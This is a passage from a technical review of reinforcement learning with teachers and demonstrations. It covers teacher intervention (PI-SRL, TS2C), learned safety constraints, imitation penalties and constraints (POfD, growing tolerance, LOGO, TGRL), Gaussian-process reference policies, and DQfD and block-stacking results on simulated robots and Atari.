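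The helicopter also became safer as it hovered closer to its target. Its rewards are negative, and the teacher averaged about −78,000 per flight. With σ = 0.0009, which kept exploration close to the teacher, PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 flights without crashing, less than half the teacher's penalty. With more noise, at σ = 0.009, it reached about −15,000 but crashed occasionally.

The starting policy also affected the result. With σ = 0.009, the agent learned to hover almost optimally when it started from a policy that sometimes crashed. When it started from one that crashed on nearly every flight, it improved but ended with a worse policy than it had reached from the better start. The researchers call this a local minimum and think the poor starting policy probably caused it.

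Martín H. and de Lope won the helicopter event at the 2009 Reinforcement Learning Competition with a different method, an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of controllers and repeatedly combines and alters them. They added clones of several error-free teachers to the first population and allowed only slight changes to the teachers' policies. According to García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this helped the algorithm reach a near-optimal controller quickly and indirectly reduced the damage. In the comparison with PI-SRL, the algorithm averaged about −14,000 per flight, slightly better than PI-SRL's best result, but crashed considerably more often. Slight changes were enough here, perhaps because the teachers, which came from a separate round of training before the competition, were already good.

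García and Fernández object that an agent that starts from prior knowledge may end up with a suboptimal policy if that knowledge leaves out important situations. They add that later exploration can take the agent into situations where it has no information about how to act, which makes damage more likely. PI-SRL deals with this danger by calling the teacher, but the teacher's advice may be as suboptimal in a new situation as it is elsewhere.

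They also criticise their own algorithm for calling the teacher only once the agent is beyond a fixed distance from the situations it knows, which may be too late. A later version, PR-SRL, makes the teacher's help more likely as that distance grows. This should prevent some accidents, but it also gives the agent less control at the edge of what it knows, where it might discover something better.

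### Teachers that intervene during training

Another common rule is for the teacher to take over whenever the learner would act too differently. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) proves that this limits how far the return of the two acting together can rise above or fall below the teacher's, and that the limits tighten as the teacher intervenes more. In the paper's example, a car is behind a slow vehicle. If the learner tries to overtake and the teacher prefers to follow, the teacher takes over every time, so the learner never completes the manoeuvre.

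Their alternative, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), compares expected results instead of actions. Let V(s) be the return the teacher would get from situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the return if the learner takes action a and the teacher acts from then on. The teacher intervenes when

V(s) − average of Q(s, a) over the learner's actions > ε

where ε is a tolerance. The joint return is then at least the teacher's minus ε/(1 − γ), and it has no upper limit. With the settings in their driving tests, ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a shortfall of up to 120 in discounted return, so it is fairly weak.

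The ceiling is gone, but the rule can still block a plan that requires several departures from the teacher. In the two-control machine, a teacher who always chooses A assigns a value of zero to setting the first control to B, which also misled the one-step learner. With any tolerance below 0.6, this teacher takes over before the learner can set the first control to B, even if the learner has already discovered that setting both controls to B earns a higher reward.

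Xue and colleagues trained learners in a driving simulator with teachers of high, medium and low quality, and tested them on roads they had not seen. TS2C reached a similar return with all three teachers within 200,000 steps. EGPO, which intervenes when the learner's action differs from the teacher's, stayed close to the teacher's level when the teacher was of medium or low quality. TS2C also had fewer crashes and lane departures during training. However, EGPO did best on a simple pendulum task. Xue and colleagues attribute this to a teacher that needed only slight adjustments, in which case staying close to it does little harm.

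TS2C has to estimate the teacher's values before it can use them. The teacher first acts for 50,000 steps with added noise, so the estimates cover more situations. Later, the teacher also intervenes when ten separately trained estimates disagree, since disagreement suggests that the learner is in an unfamiliar situation.

The safety guarantee still contains a trade-off. Let C be the expected total safety cost, such as the number of crashes, and J the expected return. If the teacher's estimates subtract η for each unit of safety cost, then

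C(joint) ≤ C(teacher) + ε/[η(1 − γ)] + [J(joint) − J(teacher)]/η

The last term grows as the joint return rises above the teacher's, so the guarantee permits more accidents when the learner does better. A larger η tightens the limit but makes the teacher more likely to intervene when the learner tries a risky improvement.

The teacher can also withdraw as the learner becomes safer. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car learns to change lanes on a busy highway. If it gets too close to another vehicle, the teacher drives for the rest of the run. The threshold for taking over rises when the teacher has intervened less than a target share of the time, and falls when it has intervened more.

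In medium traffic, the teacher earned a reward of 30.37 per run and crashed in 1% of runs. The trained learner earned 47.34 with the same crash rate and kept a safer distance from other vehicles. The teacher had learned to drive without the lane-changing task's rewards, so its reward was easy to beat. A learner without any teacher earned 43.57 but crashed in 8% of runs, so the guidance affected safety more than reward. Replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed intervention setting barely changed the reward but raised the crash rate to 6%. These results come from simulation. When the other cars followed recorded movements from a real highway, the full method crashed in 9% of runs. Huang and colleagues prove that intervention keeps the joint return within a certain distance of the teacher's, but they do not guarantee that the car meets its safety limits.

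### Safety constraints learned from demonstrations

An agent can try to learn what it must not do from demonstrations, instead of keeping a teacher on hand. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) assume that the agent knows the reward. If an expert passes up behaviour that would have earned more reward, that behaviour is probably forbidden. Their algorithm alternates between finding a high-reward policy and finding a constraint that penalises that policy more than the expert's.

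But an expert may avoid something for reasons other than safety. The parking teacher never drove below the obstacle, although that route was shorter and earned more reward. An agent that assumed the teacher avoided only unsafe routes would conclude that the lower route was unsafe. Kim and colleagues warn that constraints learned from a single task tend to forbid everything the expert did not do.

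They therefore use demonstrations of several tasks that share the same constraint. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is serving food or clearing the table, and seeing both tasks shows it more of what is allowed. In the parking example, a demonstration of another errand in which the car passed below the obstacle would show that the route was safe. But identifying a constraint exactly can take many demonstrations. Under one condition they analyse, the number of distinct expert policies needed equals the number of combinations of situation and action, which is 500 for a task with 100 situations and five actions. They aim instead for a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and is about as safe.

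Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tried to make learners less conservative without identifying the constraint. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates how likely it is that a situation belongs to the demonstrations. In situations outside the demonstrations, it discourages the learner from valuing an action more highly than the action taken in the closest demonstrated situation. It also rewards returning to familiar situations, so one unfamiliar step does not make the whole run count as bad.

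The researchers collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and compared SafeQIL with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without safety constraints. The human demonstrator had a safety cost of zero on every task.

| Task | Human reward | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | SAC reward | SAC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate to a goal | 11.39 | 5.27 | 34.22 | 27.47 | 49.15 |
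| Circle within boundaries | 24.28 | 27.06 | 29.28 | 58.81 | 392.20 |
| Press a button | 14.11 | −3.81 | 70.11 | 19.49 | 299.27 |
| Push an object | 7.46 | −0.62 | 57.20 | 1.50 | 245.36 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with SAC, but it earned less reward on all four tasks. Its safety cost was higher than the human's on every task, and it earned more reward than the human only on the circling task. Safety alone cannot explain its low reward on the other three, because the human earned more on them without any safety cost. The averages come from three training runs, and on the button task the standard deviation of the safety cost across runs exceeded its mean.

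## Simulated robots penalised for departing from a demonstrator

An imitation penalty lets an agent try any action but lowers its score for departing from the demonstrations. Researchers usually test such penalties on simulated robots, which can fall over thousands of times without damage. Common choices include Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs), HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional running robot) and Ant (four legs).

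The usual reward for these tasks gives the robot detailed feedback at every step. To make exploration hard, researchers replace it during training with a sparse reward, such as +1 for moving forward a set distance. They still use the detailed reward to score the final policy.

### A bonus for resembling the demonstrator

Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, wanted to learn from sparse rewards with very few demonstrations, even poor ones. Their method, POfD, compares the state-action distributions of the agent and the demonstrator. This distribution records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The agent therefore loses score for going where the demonstrator never went, as well as for acting differently in the same place. It maximises

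J(π) − β D(π)

where J is the expected return, D is the difference between the two distributions and β is the weight of the penalty. POfD measures D with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Between two probability distributions it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, whereas the KL divergence can be infinite.

The demonstrator's full distribution is unknown, so POfD estimates the difference with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Training repeats four steps:

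1. The agent acts in the environment and records its situations and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and on the demonstrations. It outputs q, its estimated probability that a situation and action came from the agent.
3. Each reward r becomes r − β log q.
4. The agent improves its policy on the new rewards with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

The added term is a bonus for resembling the demonstrator. It equals 4.6β when the discriminator assigns a 1% probability that the behaviour is the agent's, and 0.01β when it assigns 99%. A robot that has never earned the sparse reward still gets this feedback at every step. If the agent matches the demonstrator exactly, the discriminator cannot tell them apart, so the bonus is the same everywhere and only the environment's reward distinguishes one action from another.

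Kang and colleagues prove that the penalty helps if, early in learning, taking the demonstrator's action and then following the agent's own policy is better by some minimum margin than following the agent's policy throughout. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. Once the agent has improved enough, this assumption fails and the proof no longer justifies imitation, but POfD keeps the same β.

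In most tests of POfD, the agent had a single demonstration from a partly trained policy. On Walker2d, the demonstration scored 1,701 and POfD reached 7,687, while a policy trained on the detailed reward without demonstrations reached 6,717. POfD also outscored the demonstration on Hopper, by 3,652 to 794, and on a simulated humanoid, by 9,823 to 2,800. GAIL, an imitation method that ignores the environment's reward, often settled at or below the demonstrator's level.

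A permanent penalty therefore doesn't have to hold an agent close to its demonstrator. A short calculation explains why. Let π* be the best policy under reward alone and π_β the best under the penalised objective. Since π_β scores at least as well as π* on the penalised objective,

J(π*) − J(π_β) ≤ β [D(π*) − D(π_β)] ≤ β D(π*)

The penalty can lower the return by at most β times the distance between the best policy and the demonstrator. If distance is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between probability distributions, the loss is at most 0.69β. Kang and colleagues add up discounted visits without converting them to probabilities, which multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. The loss is still small when β is small compared with the rewards at stake. The calculation assumes that training finds the best penalised policy, which is often difficult.

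### Why a fixed penalty shifts the optimum

Jing and colleagues object to keeping penalties throughout training when the demonstrator is imperfect. They call a demonstrator imperfect if its policy is at a local optimum with a lower return than the best policy, or if it is not at an optimum at all, like a learner that stopped training early. They also treat having too few demonstrations as a kind of imperfection, because it makes the difference D harder to estimate.

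With an imperfect demonstrator, a fixed penalty can keep the learner from reaching the best return. At the best policy, the return has a slope of zero, so a small change in the policy barely lowers it, but D usually still falls as the policy moves towards the demonstrator. A small move in that direction then reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the return, so penalised training cannot settle at the best policy.

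Suppose a policy has one adjustable number x, the return is −(x − 1)², and the demonstrator uses x = 0. With a penalty of βx², the best x is 1/(1 + β), which is 0.5 at β = 1, 0.91 at β = 0.1, and 1 only when β is zero.

Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint that D may not exceed a tolerance d. In the example, the constraint is x² ≤ d. If d is at least 1, the best choice is x = 1 and the demonstrator has no effect on the final policy. If d is 0.25, the agent stops at x = 0.5, the same point it reached under the penalty with β = 1. A constraint therefore avoids the shift only when its tolerance is large enough to allow the best policy.

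A tight constraint can also change which of several routes an agent takes. In a maze experiment in *Don't Forget Your Teacher* (2019), a student can jump over some of the walls for a penalty of 2. Adding the constraint moves the student from a path with a KL divergence of about 0.89 from its teacher to a different path with a divergence of about 0.23. The shift was intended in this case, because the paper uses the teacher to control the student's behaviour.

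### A constraint that loosens during training

Nobody knows in advance how far the best policy is from the demonstrator, so Jing and colleagues start with a small tolerance and let it grow. They measure D with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar situations and actions are within each set of records with how similar they are across the two sets. Their version is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Each update works as follows:

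1. The agent runs its current policy and estimates its return, its distance from the demonstration and how small changes would affect both.
2. If no small update can satisfy the constraints, the agent ignores reward and moves closer to the demonstrator.
3. Otherwise, it looks for the update that raises the return most while keeping D within the tolerance and the KL divergence between the old and new policies below a separate limit.
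4. The tolerance grows from d to d(1 + ε).

The policy network has too many parameters for the third step to be solved exactly. Jing and colleagues therefore approximate the return and D near the current policy with linear functions, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. This reduces the problem to two unknowns, one for each constraint. If the resulting update breaks a constraint, the agent tries a smaller step in the same direction.

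At first, the method resembles pre-training, because an untrained agent is outside the tolerance and only imitates. Once the agent is inside, reward alone directs each update until it reaches the boundary again. With ε = 0.001, the tolerance doubles about every 693 updates. With ε = 0.000001, one of the other values tested, doubling takes about 693,000 updates, so the tolerance is practically fixed.

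### Six tasks and one imperfect demonstration

Jing and colleagues tested the method on six control tasks. Besides the four robots, they used MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and DoublePendulum, in which a cart balances two linked poles. The sparse reward was +1 for reaching the goal in MountainCar, keeping the last pole above a certain height in DoublePendulum, and moving a certain distance in the other four tasks. The demonstration was a single run by a partly trained policy. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and scored it using the original detailed reward.

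The experiments compared the growing tolerance with pre-training, two penalty methods and POfD. Pre-training cloned the demonstration and then continued with reward alone. One penalty method kept its weight fixed and the other annealed it, and both measured D in the same way as the constraint.

| Task | Demonstration | Pre-training | POfD | Fixed penalty | Annealed penalty | Growing tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
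| MountainCar | 81.25 | 83.35 | 45.01 | −120.29 | 79.00 | 83.46 |
| DoublePendulum | 1488.28 | 8928.79 | 628.47 | 1902.95 | 1671.78 | 9331.40 |
| Hopper | 969.71 | 1356.47 | 32.13 | 1225.03 | 1220.10 | 2329.89 |
| Walker2d | 1843.75 | 2607.38 | −1.48 | 286.23 | 282.00 | 3483.78 |
| HalfCheetah | 2109.80 | 3831.96 | 2801.59 | 1517.68 | 2592.94 | 4106.69 |
| Ant | 1942.05 | −5377.25 | −68.59 | −3711.12 | −116.89 | 2645.58 |

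Most tasks required both reward and demonstrations. On Hopper, PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, scored 17.09 without demonstrations, and an agent that only imitated the demonstration scored 118.66. The growing-tolerance method did best on all six tasks and was the only one to beat the demonstration on Ant. It outscored pre-training by 973.42 on Hopper, 876.40 on Walker2d and 402.61 on DoublePendulum. The DoublePendulum lead is less certain because pre-training's score there varied by 388.61 between runs.

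Pre-training beat the demonstration on every task except Ant, so the cloned starting policy didn't keep the agent at the demonstrator's level. Jing and colleagues think pre-training fell behind later because the clone guided exploration only at the start. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022) saw a similar pattern in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*. Their cloned agents benefited from the head start but then stopped learning, which the researchers attribute to the lack of guidance later in training.

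The penalised agents' low scores are weaker evidence for a shifted optimum than they appear. The best policy under a penalised objective cannot have a lower return than the demonstrator, because copying the demonstrator gives the same return with no penalty. Yet agents trained with the fixed penalty scored far below the demonstration on Walker2d, MountainCar and Ant. This limit on the return isn't an exact test here, because it applies to the sparse training reward and assumes complete information about the demonstrator. Still, a shifted optimum alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, and the agents probably failed to optimise the penalised objective. Jing and colleagues report that the penalty produced noisy and misleading updates.

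On Hopper and DoublePendulum, agents trained with a fixed penalty finished somewhat above the demonstration and well below agents trained with a growing tolerance, as expected if the penalty shifts the optimum. But annealing the penalty made no difference on Hopper. The penalty may not have weakened enough by the end of training, or the agent may already have been stuck for another reason.

POfD scored 3,652 on Hopper in Kang and colleagues' original test, with a demonstration worth 794, but only 32.13 in Jing and colleagues' test, with a better demonstration. Jing and colleagues attribute the low score to POfD's discriminator, a second network that makes training less stable. Differences in setup and tuning may also have contributed. Their table is therefore good evidence that a growing tolerance is easier to train in these conditions, but weak evidence that a penalty limits what an agent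 can achieve.

### What the constraint cannot do

Jing and colleagues prove that some finite tolerance always includes the best policy. This is a weak result, because a tolerance can include the best policy by including every policy. With the kind of similarity score they use, the maximum mean discrepancy between two probability distributions cannot exceed √2, about 1.41. A tolerance of √2 therefore includes the best policy but gives the agent no guidance.

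This trade-off appeared in their own tests on HalfCheetah, which kept the tolerance fixed at 1, 0.1, 0.001 or 0.000001. With a large tolerance, the constraint had almost no effect on learning, while too small a tolerance lowered the final score. Letting a small tolerance grow worked better overall than keeping it fixed, and modest changes in the growth rate made little difference. Even with a growing tolerance, if the best policy is very unlike the demonstrator's, the constraint may stop guiding the agent long before the tolerance is wide enough to include that policy.

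They also argue that an agent inside the tolerance learns only from reward and therefore converges to the best policy. This is true only if following the reward leads to that policy. In the two-control machine, the agent sets each control to B with probability p. An agent that has copied a demonstrator who chooses A starts with p below 0.375, where reward favours A. A narrow tolerance prevents the agent from reaching B, while a wide one allows it to reach B, but it still moves to A.

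The constraint can even cause the problem. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 would reach B if it followed reward from the beginning. But if p = 0.5 is outside the tolerance, the method first moves the agent towards the demonstrator, past p = 0.375, and only then optimises reward. The agent then ends at A, however wide the tolerance later becomes.

This is the first case in their definition of an imperfect demonstrator, a policy at a local optimum with a lower return than the best policy. The experiments come closer to the second case, because the researchers took demonstrations from policies that were still improving. Reward could probably guide an agent to improve on those policies, so the results provide little evidence about a demonstrator who has fully mastered an inferior technique.

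### Annealing and adapting the weight

Annealing a penalty also fails to remove a local optimum. In the two-control machine, a KL penalty can push an agent from p = 0.5 to A. By the time β falls to zero, reward also favours A, so the temporary penalty has changed the final policy.

Weakening the guidance can work well if reward leads from the demonstrator to better behaviour. Rengarajan and colleagues argue that POfD misses the best policy because demonstrations influence it throughout training. In each update of their alternative, LOGO (Learning Online with Guidance Offline), the agent first improves its policy using reward, then moves it towards the demonstrator's by at most δₖ. This limit starts large and shrinks, so the demonstrator can change the policy less and less. Jing's method instead limits the agent's distance from the demonstrator, so its tolerance has to grow for the guidance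 to fade.

Rengarajan and colleagues prove that, late in training, the second step raises the bound on the return lost in one update by at most 3Rδₖ/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. This term approaches zero as δₖ shrinks, but with R = 1 and γ = 0.99 it equals 30,000δₖ, so the guarantee is weak unless δₖ is very small.

On four simulated tasks with sparse rewards, LOGO performed almost as well as a policy trained on the detailed reward. It beat DAPG, which starts from a clone of the demonstrator and keeps using the demonstrations during training, on three of them. In another test, a wheeled robot had to reach a point while avoiding an obstacle. The demonstrator had learned to reach such points in a simple simulator without obstacles, and it almost always hit the obstacle in the new task. LOGO combined the demonstrator's guidance with data from a laser sensor and learned to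 go around the obstacle. The demonstrator was useful because it could do part of the task, although it performed poorly overall.

A fixed schedule doesn't take account of whether the demonstrator is still helping. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, adjust the imitation weight by training two policies together. The main policy learns from reward and from a teacher, while an auxiliary policy learns from reward alone. The weight on imitation is α/(1 + λ), where α is its maximum, and after each round

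λ ← λ − μ[J(main) − J(auxiliary)]

where μ is the step size and λ cannot go below zero. If the main policy earns more reward, λ falls and imitation counts for more. If the auxiliary policy is ahead, λ rises and imitation counts for less. With α = 1, the weight is 1 at λ = 0 and 0.1 at λ = 9.

The rule comes from a constraint that the main policy must earn at least as much reward as the auxiliary one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the adjustable weight solves this constrained problem if the rewards and the imitation term are bounded. Their imitation term is a cross-entropy, which can become infinite, like the KL divergence, so in practice they cap it.

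One test task is a maze in which the student must touch a button that reveals which of two locations holds the goal. The teacher has this information from the start and never goes to the button. A student that only imitates the teacher therefore guesses at the junction and succeeds half the time. TGRL learned to succeed every time, even with a teacher that reached the goal in only 40% of runs. On a harder task called Lava Crossing, students succeeded 97% of the time with an 80% teacher and 65% of the time with a 40% teacher. A learner trained only on reward never succeeded on this task.

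In another task, a simulated hand had to turn a pen using only touch. The teacher could also observe the pen's position and speed, and succeeded 78% of the time. Training on reward alone succeeded 47% of the time, imitation alone 54%, and TGRL 73%. TGRL's weight on imitation started high and fell during training, which worked better than any fixed weight tested.

The method depends on the auxiliary policy learning something useful. If it doesn't, the main policy keeps outperforming it and the weight on imitation stays high, even if a better policy exists. The two policies share a store of experience, which helped in tests but doesn't guarantee that the auxiliary policy will improve. Even a successful auxiliary policy may not be enough. In the two-control machine, it could start at p = 0.5 and reach B while the main policy copied the demonstrator's A. The comparison would then remove the teacher's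 influence, but the main policy would still be at a local optimum of the reward. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that an imitation policy can be a local optimum when the agent must behave very differently from its teacher, and suggest adding incentives to explore.

### When the cloned demonstrator is overconfident

A KL penalty also needs a reference policy for situations that the demonstrations don't include, so engineers usually train a neural network on the demonstrations to supply one. For continuous actions, such as the force at a joint, the network often outputs a normal distribution. Its mean is the most likely action, and its standard deviation measures how much the action varies. Rudner and colleagues found that the standard deviation can shrink in situations further from the demonstrations, where it should grow.

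The KL divergence from the learner to the reference contains the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ and μ₀ are the mean actions of the learner and the reference, and σ₀ is the reference's standard deviation. For a fixed gap between the means, the penalty grows as the inverse square of σ₀. The slope of the penalty grows just as fast.

A simple task shows two separate effects. Suppose the reference's mean action is 0, the best action is 1, and the reward for an action a is −(a − 1)²/2. The learner adjusts its mean action by plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.01, under a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

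| Reference's standard deviation | Gap term at the best action | Best mean action under the penalty | Factor that multiplies the distance to it at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.989 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.001 | −9.01 |

As the reference's standard deviation shrinks, the penalised optimum moves almost all the way to the reference's mean. At a standard deviation of 0.01, training also becomes unstable, because each step overshoots the penalised optimum and ends nine times as far from it as it started. The objective has a single peak at every standard deviation, so the learner is not stuck at a lesser local optimum. A small enough step size would let it reach the peak, but the penalty would still have shifted that peak away from the task's own optimum.

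The clone becomes overconfident because it is trained only to predict the demonstrated actions. The data contain no evidence about how uncertain it should be in other situations, so its output there depends on how the network extrapolates. In a simulated task of opening a door with a robot hand, the clone's variance was small near the demonstrations, fell almost to zero further away, and kept shrinking during training. Its mean action far from the demonstrations was often poor, so the low variance made the penalty pull the learner strongly towards bad actions.

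To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues took a reference whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best performance, kept those means fixed, and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 everywhere. For a gap of 1 between the means, the penalty terms are 50, 100 and 500. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, and returns rose more slowly or collapsed. At still smaller variances, the numbers became too large for the computer to represent.

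To fix this, they replace the neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between a new situation and the recorded ones. Its variance is small near the demonstrations, where its prediction follows the data, and returns to a larger default far from them, where the data provide little information. The penalty is therefore strong where the demonstrator's action is known and weaker elsewhere, which lets the learner explore there.

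The door task came with 25 demonstrations, each 200 steps long, and gave a reward only for success. With the Gaussian process as its reference policy, the learner reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps. AWAC, which limits departures from stored data without an explicit reference policy, needed four times as many steps to do as well. Most of the other methods learned nothing useful.

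In a second test on the door task, several references had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time on their own, and differed only in their variances. With variances from neural-network methods, the learner reached at most 20% success and later got worse, while with the Gaussian process's variance it reached nearly 100%. The task and reward were also the same, so a local optimum in the reward cannot explain the difference. The poor results came from the reference's variances, though someone who saw only the 20% result might have blamed the demonstrator or the starting policy.

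Simpler repairs were not enough. The failed references already had a minimum variance of about 0.01. This limits the size of the penalty, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards the clone's poor actions in unfamiliar situations, because the variance does not rise there. Combining several networks prevented the collapse only in some regions. Rudner and colleagues also tried a Laplace distribution, whose penalty slope grows as 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². It helped slightly on Ant, but the learner still picked up no useful behaviour on the door task or a pen-turning task.

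The Gaussian process worked as well with one demonstration of HalfCheetah as with 15. It is slower with more data, because the time needed to compute the penalty is proportional to the square of the number of recorded steps. A round of training took 16 seconds with 1,000 recorded steps and 47 seconds with 15,000. With a neural network, it took 12 seconds in both cases.

The remedy does not correct the shifted optimum wherever the demonstrator has acted consistently. The demonstrators here were all successful experts, if not always optimal ones, so matching them closely did little harm. If a demonstrator repeatedly used an inferior technique, the Gaussian process would predict that technique with low uncertainty too, and the penalty would be strongest in the situations where the learner most needed to try something else.

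## Atari players and robot hands that learn from recorded demonstrations

An imitation penalty acts on a policy's action probabilities. Many agents instead estimate the value of each action, which is the expected return from taking it and then following the agent's usual policy, and choose the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent can imitate a demonstrator by giving demonstrated actions higher estimates. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to 42 Atari games. The human demonstrator was excellent at some games and poor at others, so the scores show how the same algorithm does with strong and weak demonstrators.

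### A margin in favour of the demonstrator

The algorithm, DQfD, first trains on the human recordings alone for 750,000 updates. It then plays the game and learns from a mixture of the recordings and its own experience. When its memory is full, it overwrites its own oldest experience but never the recordings.

Ordinary value learning works badly in the first stage, because the recordings contain no evidence about actions the human didn't take. The network may guess very high values for those actions, and the errors then spread to the estimates for earlier situations. DQfD therefore adds a margin loss for each recorded situation:

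max over actions a of [Q(a) + m(a)] − Q(demonstrated action)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and m(a) is 0 for the demonstrated action and 0.8 for every other action. The loss reaches zero only when the demonstrated action's estimated value is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action, whether or not the demonstrated action is actually the best.

For example, suppose the demonstrator chose A in some situation, but B is better. If the estimates match the true values below, the margin loss is 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.3, so training raises A's estimate and lowers B's even though both are correct. The last column shows the estimates that minimise the sum of the margin loss and the three squared errors.

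| Action | True value | Estimate with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent now prefers A. More experience with B will not change this as long as the two losses keep the same weights, because these estimates are already the best ones for the combined objective. If B were worth 3, however, the estimates would be 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, and the agent would choose B. With these weights, the agent prefers the worse action only when the two true values differ by less than 1.

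DQfD also compresses rewards to a logarithmic scale, where one point counts as 0.69 and 25,000 points count as 10.1, so the margin is more likely to hide a small improvement than a large one.

### How often DQfD beat its demonstrator

The human played each game between three and twelve times. During the first million steps of play, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent trained without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best human recording in 14 games and the worst in 29. An agent trained only to imitate scored lower than the human in every game.

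| Game | Best human score | DQfD | Similar agent without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 99,320 | 105,929 | 22,290 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Private Eye | 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 |
| Breakout | 79 | 308 | 275 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,930 | 2,200 |
| Video Pinball | 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 |

DQfD beat the best human recording in 14 games, but the agent without demonstrations also beat the recording in 11 of them, so the human was easy to beat in most of these games. Across all the games, the agent without demonstrations ended with a higher score than DQfD in 22, often by a small amount. In Video Pinball it scored five times as much as DQfD, whose score stayed within the human's range. The two agents differ in more than the margin loss, so the comparison can't show that the loss caused DQfD's lower scores.

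In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, DQfD scored far below the human demonstrator, but an agent trained without demonstrations learned almost nothing. Rewards are rare in these games, and the recordings led DQfD to some of them.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, object that the margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. The three-action example shows that this can happen in a recorded situation, but it doesn't happen in every game. In Road Runner, agents usually exploit the scoring in a way that looks very different from human play, and DQfD scored about 50,000, matching the agent without demonstrations and beating the human's best of 20,200. The loss applies only to recorded situations, and an agent that plays differently soon leaves them. Hester and colleagues tested DQfD without the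 margin loss on only two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, where the human was far better than any agent. Removing the loss lowered the scores there, but those games couldn't show whether it holds an agent back when the demonstrator is weak.

### Imitating only where the demonstrator's action looks better

Nair and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. Their agent has two networks. The actor chooses a movement, and the critic estimates its value. Training works as follows:

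1. Each update draws 1,024 examples from the agent's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations.
2. The critic learns from all of them, and the actor moves towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
3. For each demonstrated situation, the critic compares the demonstrator's action with the one the actor would choose now.
4. If the demonstrator's action has the higher estimate, the update also pulls the actor towards it. Otherwise the agent ignores the demonstration.
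5. Some runs start from a situation picked at random from a demonstration, with that demonstration's final arrangement as the goal.

The imitation loss is

Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² × [1 if Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)), otherwise 0]

where sᵢ is a demonstrated situation, aᵢ the demonstrator's action and π(sᵢ) the actor's. In the three-action example, an accurate critic would pull an actor that chose C towards A but leave alone one that chose B. The demonstrations lose their influence one situation at a time as the agent surpasses them, with no schedule to set.

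The agent also learns from failed runs through an earlier technique, Hindsight Experience Replay, which stores each run a second time as if the arrangement the agent reached had been the goal.

Nair and colleagues used a sparse reward, given only when every block is in place, and a step reward, which rises with each block placed. The first block starts in position, so a tower of six requires five successful placements. The table shows success rates.

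| Blocks and reward | Filtered imitation | Filtered imitation with resets | Cloning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – |

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded in the tests. The results for tall towers come from only two runs for four or five blocks and one for six.

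Cloning followed by reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. Cloning had trained the agent's actor but not its critic, and the critic's arbitrary estimates destroyed the actor's skills in the first round of reinforcement learning, so the agent wasn't stuck near its demonstrator.

The agent got stuck when the researchers removed the imitation loss and kept the demonstrations only in its memory. In the four-block task, it placed one more block and then stopped, because trying to place another could knock over blocks that had already earned reward. If success gains one block and failure loses one, trying increases the expected reward only when it succeeds more than half the time, and an agent that has stopped trying will never become that reliable. Nair and colleagues describe this as a local optimum. Imitation helped the agent escape it by pushing it to keep building.

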